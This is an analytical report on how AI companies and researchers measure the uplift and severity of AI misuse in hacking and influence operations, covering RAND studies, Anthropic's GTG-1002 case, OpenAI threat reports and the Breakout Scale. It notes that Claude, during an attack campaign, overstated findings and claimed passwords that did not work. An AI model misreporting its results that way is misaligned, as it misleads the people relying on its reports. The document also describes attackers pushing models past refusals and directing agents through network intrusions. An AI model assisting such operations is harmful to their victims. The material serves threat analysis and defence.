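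The gap remains large on some tests. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American assessment, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. A hacker who needs that skill may still gain a lot from a closed model.

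A new free model isn't necessarily a better hacking tool than earlier ones. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Kimi's developer reduced the offensive abilities of its next release, K3.1 Pro. But people who have downloaded an older model can keep it, so the open-weight baseline can hardly fall, though it may stop rising.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario. If companies compare each model only with what already exists, they may accept one small increase in risk after another until the total is very large. The report proposes that companies or regulators first decide how much risk they will tolerate, and judge each increase against that fixed limit. It adds that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. In the example, if ministries made their email systems twice as hard to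 break into, each job in the second year would take 50 hours with the company's model, and the group would finish 24 jobs, fewer than in the first year.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline of this sort in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides which dangerous abilities to test for before it releases a model. One condition is that the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor by using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI. A tenfold cut in cost could therefore count as new under the framework, whereas OpenAI's threat analysts could treat it as a more efficient version of something familiar. The framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so few of the operations in threat reports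 would come near that threshold.

A fixed baseline gets harder to use each year, because it requires estimating what hackers would be doing if they still had only the tools of 2021. It is better for tracking how far the threat has grown, but a comparison with today's free models is more useful for working out what one company's model adds.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

If the ministry in the example installs an important security update 100 hours after its publication, an attack on the flaw it fixes comes too late if it takes 400 hours but succeeds if it takes 40. The change in speed is a matter of degree, but it changes the outcome in kind because the attack now finishes before the defenders install the update. The company's model didn't make this difference, though, because the attacker could also have finished in time with the open-weight model. Anthropic makes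 the same kind of argument about the Russian group that rebuilt its malware after every detection.

Analysts rarely know where such limits lie, so they rely on simpler signs that something fundamental has changed.

One is a *new technique*. Defenders have no rules or habits for dealing with a method they have never seen, and OpenAI considers novel cyber operations generally the most serious because they are unpredictable. But an analyst can make almost any operation seem new or familiar by describing it more finely or more broadly. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites with it. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the operations in its report used no entirely new techniques, because the flaw was new but the general method of exploiting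 flaws in web software was old. Novelty is also a weak guide to harm, since stolen passwords still give attackers access to many systems.

An operation may instead matter because of who carried it out. If lone individuals can do what only governments could do before, there are far more potential attackers, and some will not be restrained, as states are, by fear of retaliation. The hacktivist, for example, worked alone but got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 organisations and built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. Anthropic believes that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. To apply this test, however, an analyst has to know what the person could do without AI, which is Y(b) again. Someone who plans a custom scanner for stolen keys may not have started as a beginner. The test also almost never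 counts a state operation as a fundamental change, because the state could already have hired the people.

*The loss of a human bottleneck* is easier to connect to an outcome. In a chain of tasks, the work that only people can do limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does 360 hours of the same 400-hour job ten times faster, while experts must still do the remaining 40. The job then takes 36 + 40 = 76 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the AI part took no time, the job could not be more than ten times faster. Once AI can also do the last 40 hours of work, that limit disappears, and one operator can run many attacks at the same time. Anthropic reports a change of this kind, with individual operators handling dozens of victims in parallel.

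But when one bottleneck is removed, another step may simply become the limit. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A company that sees only the AI's part of the work may not be able to tell which step was limiting the operation.

Companies often point to *greater autonomy*, meaning that the AI acts for longer with less direction. This has a big practical advantage because a company can observe it directly in its logs, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. It is weaker as a measure of severity, because an agent can run all night without achieving anything. Computer worms have also spread without human direction since the 1980s, so acting alone can't be what is new. AI agents add the ability to study an unfamiliar system and choose the next step, and an analyst who relies on this test should describe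 that ability as well as count the hours without supervision.

OpenAI's framework combines several of these signs. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which OpenAI classes as a significant increase in existing risks. The "Critical" level is for a "qualitatively new threat vector". A model reaches it if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI first gave a model the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

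OpenAI thus treats the removal of a bottleneck as a difference of degree. Anthropic based its "fundamental shift" claim of November 2025 largely on how much of the work people no longer had to do, which would fit OpenAI's High level better than its Critical level. The Astra rating also concerns what a model can do with the right tools and access, so it doesn't contradict a threat report that finds only modest gains among the people who actually misused an earlier model.

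### What controlled studies have measured

The research organisation RAND ran the main experiment on hacking for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND randomly gave AI to half of 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each forming a complete attack.

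Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in speed, so chance could account for them. The speed figures are also harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed, and the people who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it.

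Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. The models' safeguards also blocked at least one request from half of those with AI, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. People in the first study had used chatbots and had eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and a little human help when a process got stuck. The retest had no control group, so it measured what agents can do rather than how much they add to a person's work. Still, those two measures differ little when a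 novice can simply start the agent and wait. In less than a year, the harder tasks, which almost nobody had finished even with a chatbot, had come within a novice's reach.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a larger comparison, from a 72-hour hacking competition. The analysis covers 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams without AI, on 36 challenges. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the teams without AI. But teams chose their own group, and those that could set up an AI agent may have been more skilled or committed. The comparison can't separate that from the effect of AI.

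On the defenders' side, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) includes a pilot in which eight PhD students repaired security flaws in software. Repairs took 13.8 minutes on average with AI and 15.6 without. The AI-assisted repairs passed slightly more security tests but slightly fewer tests of whether the program still worked. With eight people, these differences mean very little, but the pilot shows why a study should measure quality as well as speed.

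A threat report cannot simply use any of these figures as the uplift for a state actor. RAND's participants were below expert level, whereas an intelligence service can assign trained staff to one target for months. The control group had no AI, so the experiment did not measure uplift over an open-weight model. The participants also attacked systems that were built to be vulnerable and had no defenders watching. AISI notes the same limit in its simulated networks, which lack active defenders and carry no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder who triggers an alarm may lose all their access, so the tests could overstate how useful AI would be in practice. They could also understate it, because real hackers can find ways round refusals, combine several models and learn over many weeks.

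Two biology studies show that AI can improve novices' test results without a similar improvement in their practical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based questions from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap between test and practice is probably narrower for hacking, because both take place on a computer and an AI agent can do the work itself. Measuring how much narrower would require records of what happened after real misuse. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build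 a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity elsewhere.

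## What each company can see, selects and stands to gain

The RAND researchers recommend linking AI misuse to malicious activity elsewhere, which would require combining records held by different organisations. AI companies have the prompts, while security firms and victims have the malware and know what the attackers took. Even if they all defined "uplift" and "severity" the same way, they could disagree about an operation because each had examined a different part of it. Companies also choose which cases to publish and have an interest in how those cases look.

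### What a company's own records show

A company that runs a chatbot sees what its users type and what the model answers. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the Russian-speaking criminal had not used its models to run any of his tools. He had asked for building blocks, such as code for reading the passwords saved in a browser, and had "likely" assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not trace the Korean-language operators' malware to ChatGPT, but it wrote that they might still have been using its models while they prepared their attacks.

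A company in this position can find no evidence of harm even when harm occurred. The code for reading browser passwords looks the same whether the person who requested it robbed a thousand people or gave up the next day. The request also often looks like a legitimate programmer's. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and says it judges patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges.

Coding agents leave a much fuller record than chats do, because the model runs commands and reads the results. Anthropic could give rough timings for GTG-1002, its espionage case. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Copying and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. OpenAI had nothing comparable for the phishing group UTA0388, whose members took code away and used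 it elsewhere. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 banned accounts they studied had misused Claude Code. Anthropic can therefore document break-ins that a company with mostly chat users would have to guess at, even if both companies' users did equal damage.

An agent's record can also mislead. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An analyst who counted every success Claude claimed would have overestimated the harm. The record also covers only the agent's own work. Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, but could not follow those teams' later activity through Claude.

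Google can also see misuse from the victim's side, because its Mandiant staff investigate break-ins. QUIETVAULT, a program Google found in real use in 2025, steals software developers' access tokens and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. The company that provides the AI tool might see only an odd request from a customer's own machine. But if hackers asked a chatbot for advice and then typed the commands themselves, investigators may find no trace of the AI on the victim's network.

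### The same hackers seen from different sides

OpenAI and the security firm Volexity both studied UTA0388. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes what Volexity found in the attacks, including five successive versions of the group's malware. The early versions gave the attackers a simple way to send commands, and later ones encrypted the traffic. OpenAI saw requests to move from plain to encrypted connections, which appear to be part of the malware's development.

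Volexity had to infer that the group used AI. Its analysts, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, warned that no single clue could prove it. They reached "a high degree of confidence" from the evidence as a whole, including nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns. OpenAI knew from its own logs that the group used AI, and asked how much the AI had added.

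The two findings are compatible, but they give readers different impressions. Volexity's clues suggest that, with AI, the group ran more campaigns, and ran them faster and more carelessly, than it otherwise might have. OpenAI saw small improvements to emails and code, and judged that they made the group incrementally more efficient. Many such improvements could together explain the pace that Volexity noticed. Checking this would require matching the dates of the prompts to the dates of the attacks, and knowing what the group did with DeepSeek.

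The hotel Wi-Fi campaign allows a closer comparison. Microsoft (2026) calls the campaign CaptiveCrunch and attributes it to Storm-2945, a part of Midnight Blizzard that appears to be the group Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Microsoft examined network traffic, malware and the web panel the operators used to control infected computers. It concluded that AI had supported "a significant portion" of the operations. Anthropic, which had watched the actor use Claude, wrote that AI was involved "at every point".

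Each company could explain something that the other saw only from outside. Microsoft noticed that the actor kept rapidly changing its main malware, and Anthropic had seen the AI agents that rebuilt it. In July, Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks. It had noticed similar equipment and management systems at several venues, and suspected that the attackers had reached services that many venues shared. In September, Anthropic reported that the actor had used stolen administrator passwords at companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Microsoft could tell defenders which internet addresses and files to look for, and saw compromised networks in several countries.

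Microsoft's public evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion about AI use. One password-stealing program contained tidy comments explaining each decision, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections, and Microsoft wrote that the author "might have" used AI to write it. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so some of its confidence may rest on what they had seen. Anthropic supported its own attribution partly by pointing to similarities with public reports about Midnight Blizzard. The two accounts therefore corroborate each other less than independent investigations would. Even so, Microsoft's evidence that the malware and the compromised networks exist doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs.

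The campaign tricked people into entering a code on a genuine Microsoft page, which signed the attacker in to their account. Microsoft didn't consider this technique fundamentally new, but thought that people might trust the request more if it appeared while they were connecting to hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's claim that the burden had shifted to defenders was about how fast the actor could rebuild its tools. An analyst could fairly conclude from Microsoft's account alone that the campaign was familiar, or from Anthropic's alone that it had shifted the burden to defenders.

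### Which cases reach the public

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Selecting cases this way is sensible when the aim is to warn people, but it makes them a poor basis for comparing companies.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each find 100 operations in a year. In 80 of them the hackers asked only for advice, in 15 they had the model build tools, and in 5 the model broke into networks. Alder publishes its five worst cases, and Birch picks five at random.

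| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Operations found | 100 | 100 |
| Operations in which AI broke in | 5 | 5 |
| Cases published | 5 worst | 5 at random |
| Break-ins by AI among the published cases | 5 | Most likely none |

The chance that Birch's sample contains no break-in by AI is

(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) × (92/97) × (91/96) ≈ 0.77

So about three times in four, someone comparing the two reports would think that only Alder had a serious problem, although the misuse was identical.

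The same practice can hide a trend. If both companies find 200 operations the next year in the same proportions, the number of break-ins by AI doubles to ten. Alder again publishes five, so its report looks much as it did before. A company's size also matters, because one with ten times as many users will tend to have a more severe worst case, even if its users are no more dangerous on average.

A similar contrast appears in Anthropic's publications. In most of the hacking operations in its September report, AI carried out or directed the attack. Guru and colleagues looked at a much wider group of 832 accounts, from March 2025 to March 2026, and found that 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other tools, while only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The average account scored 46.8 out of 100 for risk, and GTG-1002 scored 100. The September cases are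 mostly later, so a real change in behaviour could explain part of the difference, but selecting notable cases must explain some of it. Even the wider group is not a true cross-section, because the team chose accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail to classify.

Alder could correct the false impression in its report by adding that AI broke into networks in 5 of the 100 operations it found. For such counts to be comparable, companies would also have to count the same thing. OpenAI counts networks of accounts, while Guru and colleagues counted single accounts. The GTG-1002 operators used many accounts at once, so their campaign would count once by OpenAI's method and many times by Guru and colleagues' method.

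A company can't count misuse it never detects. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, argued in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that a state group wanting secrecy would avoid Claude and build something of its own. She suspected that the GTG-1002 hackers wanted publicity, to send Washington a message. Nobody has produced evidence for that motive, and the group hid its connections and disguised its requests. But her point about secrecy is sound. Some groups already work where AI companies can't see them, as UNC6508 did by running an open model inside its victims' cloud systems.

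### What the companies stand to gain

A company can benefit from rating misuse of its model as mild, because this can reassure customers and regulators that the model gives criminals little help. It can also benefit from rating misuse as severe, if this makes the company look vigilant and strengthens its case for laws it favours or products it sells.

OpenAI's October 2025 report contains some evidence that the company wanted to reassure readers. In the summary, OpenAI reported finding no new offensive capabilities, then added that its models had "consistently refused outright malicious requests". It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Choosing to publish these flattering facts doesn't show that OpenAI softened its judgment of any hacking case. Google, which had different commercial interests, described similar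 use of Gemini in nearly the same words.

In a later case, OpenAI instead had an interest in overstating the severity. It found accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to make posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices in America. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* pointed out that the company is not a neutral party, since it has sought hundreds of millions of dollars to build American data centres. Yet OpenAI put this campaign and a related one in the bottom two of six impact categories. Ben Nimmo, its principal investigator, stressed that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign of the campaign succeeding. OpenAI therefore passed up an easy chance to discredit opponents of data centres by exaggerating. Its interest could still have influenced its decision to publish the case, since people may remember the fake accounts and forget the low rating.

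Anthropic has openly used GTG-1002 to argue for policies. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, testified under oath in December 2025 before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security. He asked for government testing of AI models, better channels for sharing information about threats, and more investment in defenders. In his written statement, he also called for keeping advanced chips from China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, and mentioned an Anthropic tool that checks code for security flaws. Anthropic would have reason to say all this whether it had exaggerated the case or sincerely believed the danger was growing.

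The harshest accusation came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who according to The Stack wrote that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. His remarks contained no evidence of that motive, and none of Graham's three requests mentioned open models. LeCun also had an interest in how open models were regulated, because Meta had released some.

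Security vendors face similar temptations. In May 2026, Google published its account of hackers' use of AI alongside a description of its own AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, and Microsoft followed its findings on CaptiveCrunch with a long list of its security products. But a defender who distrusts Microsoft can still search a network for the files and addresses it published, while readers of Anthropic's first report on GTG-1002 had no similar way to check its claims.

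### The dispute over GTG-1002

Within days of that report, security researchers complained that it contained no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders use to look for an intruder. One of them, who writes as djnn, said in a post quoted by The Stack that a normal threat report would also name the attackers' tools and classify their techniques. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said in a post quoted by CyberScoop that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing products could already detect the methods it described. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

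Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied in CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but didn't want to release them publicly. Graham later testified that partners, including other leading AI companies, had received them. If so, Anthropic met much of the need to protect possible victims, but didn't help outsiders check its account.

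The claim that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work drew as much doubt. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why attackers should get such good results from models that frustrated everyone else. Anthropic had written that the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns "confirm" the figure, but it did not show the calculation. It also changed how it described the figure, which was a share of "tactical work" in the full report and of "the campaign" in the shorter summary. In Graham's testimony, the figure was first a share of the work that had previously required people and then a share of the campaign's tasks.

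These are different quantities. Measured by working time, Claude's share in the two timed examples would be about 95 to 97 percent, if Claude's shortest time is paired with people's shortest, and longest with longest. But Klein said that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Suppose they spent 500 hours building it, and the attacks then took 1,000 hours of Claude's time and 150 hours of theirs. Claude's share of the working time would be 87 percent for the attacks but 61 percent for the whole project. Anthropic's figure could therefore be accurate for the attacks but misleading about how much skilled human work the campaign needed.

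Klein and Graham also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham called this estimate preliminary and described the AI's work as that of a ten-person team under one human operator. That would make the AI's share 10/11, or 91 percent, so this may be the earlier estimate in another form. Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks the AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

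Critics also pointed to the low success rate. SC Media put it at roughly 10 to 17 percent, taking "a handful" to mean three to five of about 30 targets. The targets may have had good defences, or the method may have worked badly. Ars Technica asked whether attackers relying more on people would have done better, but nobody can tell without a comparable campaign run by people. A low rate may also be good enough for spies, since one who attacks 30 targets at once and gets into four gains more than one who carefully attacks five and gets into two. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, so the attackers may have run out of time on some targets.

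SC Media also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified a Chinese state group, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Graham gave some of the reasoning in December. The network that hid the group's connections provided technical evidence, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators worked Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays. Office hours and holidays are fairly weak evidence, since a careful impostor could copy them. Klein had said Anthropic held other evidence it could not disclose.

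By the time of the hearing, the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Anthropic accepted that most of the attempts had failed, that the methods were not fundamentally new, and that people had approved the important steps. Klein said this was why the company had not called the attack fully automatic. The Republican chairmen who arranged the hearing had used a similarly measured description, "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). But at the hearing, one of the chairmen spoke of campaigns with "little to no human interaction". A Democratic member spoke of an attack on "our country", although Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

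Guru and colleagues added some technical detail in June 2026. The attackers had run Claude Code on a version of Linux made for security testing and connected it to open-source attack tools. They had used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and dozens of accounts with a medium risk score had each used about as many. This supports both Beaumont's view that the methods were ordinary and Anthropic's view that the unusual part was how the AI chained them together. But Klein was one of the paper's three authors, and the score of 100 comes from Anthropic's own scale, so the paper doesn't provide independent confirmation.

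Later events have answered Tentler's broader doubt by showing that attackers can get agents to do this kind of work. By 2026, RAND's researchers had watched Claude Code complete chains of attack tasks with little help, and Microsoft had seen an AI-supported campaign in victims' networks. For GTG-20006, Anthropic named the malware and published indicators of compromise, as its critics had wanted it to do the year before. But the public evidence that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign still comes only from Anthropic.

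## Two severity scales in use: the Breakout Scale and ARiES

A company can avoid some of the trouble with words like "incremental" by scoring each case on a published scale. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. They have no common scale for hacking. Anthropic has built its own, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100 and applies to accounts that misuse its models for cyber activity.

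### The six categories of the Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, published the scale through Brookings in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* explains that even the people who run influence operations struggle to measure their effect, and that outside researchers usually don't know what the operators were trying to achieve. Nimmo therefore based the rating on things that outsiders can observe as soon as the content appears and that other researchers can check, mainly where the content went and who passed it on.

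| Category | What the analyst has to observe |
|---|---|
| 1 | The content spreads in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads in several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
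| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Suppose someone invents a story that a mayor took a bribe. It starts in one party's Facebook group (Category 1), and the same people copy it to Telegram (2). Football fans and local traders pick it up on both platforms (3). A newspaper prints it (4), a candidate for parliament repeats it (5), and the council suspends the mayor (6).

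The categories are ranked, but nothing in their definitions makes the step from 3 to 4 as large as the step from 1 to 2, so an average of several ratings has no clear meaning. Category 6, the highest, also has an odd second criterion, a call for violence. This criterion concerns an operation's content rather than its spread, so on a literal reading an operation could reach Category 6 with a post that almost nobody saw.

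### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI was already using the Breakout Scale in May 2024, in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. The report covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

The first Category 4 rating in this series came in February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that wrote short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident and former professor at the Communist Party's main training school. The comments drew little engagement. The accounts also turned Chinese texts into long Spanish articles about America's social problems. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador ran these articles, often on the day ChatGPT produced them.

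OpenAI chose Category 4 because the news sites had a wide readership, although it couldn't tell how many people had read these articles. At least one article was labelled as sponsored, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a news organisation, so some of the placements were probably paid for. Nimmo's word "amplified" suggests that a newspaper picked up a story, which is different from selling space for it. If paid space counts, an operation can reach Category 4 by buying placements, without persuading any editor that the story is worth running.

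OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating in October 2026, to the Russian operation in Latin America that it calls "Dark Clark". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers an Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", in which the operators pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the same operators' social media comments Category 2. Rating the two parts separately is more informative than the single Category 4 rating for Sponsored Discontent, which reflected the articles but not the weak comments.

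Bogus Bylines also raises the question of what counts as mainstream media. The nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize, though one had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Staff don't review posts in that section before publication, so it works more like a social network than a newspaper.

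The ratings of 2, 4 and 5 were each the highest OpenAI had given so far. The highest rating in a growing collection can only stay the same or rise, and OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, so these ratings don't show a steady escalation. Low ratings continued throughout, as with the campaign about data centres in June 2026, where OpenAI found no meaningful breakout.

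### The Stop News revision

Stop News is the Russian operation whose British "partnerships" turned out to be fictional. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2. OpenAI could correct the rating because it rested on public evidence. VIGINUM and other researchers could examine the websites without seeing any ChatGPT logs.

Anyone who plots OpenAI's ratings by year should change the 2024 entry as well. OpenAI lowered the rating from 3 to 2 to correct a mistake in the original evidence, so the change doesn't mean the operation shrank.

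Audience size played little part in the new rating. By August 2025, a YouTube channel linked to the operation had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI still chose Category 2 because it saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them. A newspaper article with only 500 readers could be rated Category 4. Nimmo reasoned that journalists and celebrities can carry a story to new audiences, while a view count alone doesn't show that it reached any. Views are also easy to fake. The category is therefore often a poor guide to how many people saw something.

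### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them.

| Operation | Category | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | 4 | Daily broadcasts, Telegram channels, local news outlets |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | 3 | Several platforms, with sympathetic channels spreading the content |
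| Fake news for the Awami League, a party in Bangladesh | 3 | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 3 | Activity on several social media platforms |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | 2 | Only the network's own websites and accounts |
| Election manipulation platform in Malaysia | 2 | Several platforms, no breakout |
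| Network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | 2 | Only its own media and amplifier accounts |
| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Editorial work for Russian state media | None | None |

Some of these ratings don't follow Nimmo's tests closely. Category 3 requires several communities as well as several platforms, but Anthropic mentioned only platforms when it explained the UAE rating. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok but no evidence that they had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. OpenAI similarly described Stop News, a Category 2 operation, as activity on several platforms "without significant breakout to authentic communities". Anthropic used nearly the same words for the Malaysian case, which it put in Category 2.

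Anthropic's analysts may have treated the Bangladeshi channels as separate communities because they couldn't identify all of the operation's own channels. That would be defensible, but the report doesn't give this explanation. Without it, someone comparing the two companies' cases would conclude that the Bangladeshi operation had spread further than Stop News, though the evidence hardly supports that.

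The treatment of broadcasters is inconsistent too. The MEK network used television, satellite and shortwave radio, and got a 2 because the outlets were its own. The Central African operation got a 4. It ran through Radio Lengo Songo, which Russia's Wagner Group created and funded, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic listed the station's own broadcasts among its reasons for the 4, but an analyst who applied the MEK reasoning would have left them out. There is still a good argument for the higher rating, because other local news outlets also carried the material.

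The unrated case may have had one of the largest audiences. People working for Russian state outlets used Claude to write articles, captions and voice-over scripts, and at least one piece aired. Anthropic found that state media gave the operations in its report their widest authentic reach. It matched one text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but couldn't determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude. The Breakout Scale fits such a case badly because it measures how far a story spreads from where it was planted, and a story planted on an international television channel has a large audience before it spreads.

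Two analysts using the same definitions could therefore disagree about what counts as a community, whether an operator's own station is mainstream media, and whether paid articles count as amplification. The case studies give one rating per operation and don't report whether a second analyst independently reached the same rating.

### Two descriptions of the actor behind A2Z

The companies sometimes describe the same actor. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation called A2Z, and it later recognised the actor behind it in Anthropic's 2025 account. OpenAI saw a known offender who had returned on another company's service. Anthropic described a business that sold "influence as a service", using invented people on social media to promote political narratives for clients.

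The descriptions are compatible, but they raise different concerns. If an actor comes back after a ban, the company's enforcement looks less effective than it did when the case closed. A supplier with paying clients can change its politics with each contract, so a reader can't infer its next target from its last one. A government official would want to know both, but would have had to read both companies' reports and notice the connection.

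Anthropic also doubted that the Breakout Scale could capture this operation. The operation's invented people were meant to build relationships and settle into communities, and an operation like that can succeed without any post going viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up this objection. It accepts Nimmo's scale for operations that need wide exposure, but proposes a new framework that also considers how deeply an operation has entered a community, people's individual conversations with AI, and information held in the models themselves. These are harder to observe from outside than a newspaper article, which is why Nimmo kept to visible spread.

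The MEK case shows how measuring visible spread can miss risks to a small number of people. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts in Iran, who apparently didn't know. They also built profiles of people inside the country, including their arrest histories. The operation may have put a few dozen people in danger, but an audience that small will never raise the category.

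The UAE operation targeted an even smaller audience. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council, with restrictions to keep the UAE out of both speeches. In its list of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic gave the operation a 3 and wrote that a higher category would need evidence of broad public attention or policy impact.

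### High spread with little AI, and the reverse

The Breakout Scale rates an operation regardless of who or what did the work. Dark Clark, the Category 5 case, used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Overall, OpenAI thought the operation closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI had made some of the work easier.

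One of its hoaxes shows how an operation can be rated so high. According to the operators' own reports, in May 2026 they sent an email that appeared to be from an education authority in Lima. It told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles hold responsible for atrocities. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The hoax needed little more than one convincing email, and a well-known politician's comment is the kind of evidence that Category 5 calls for.

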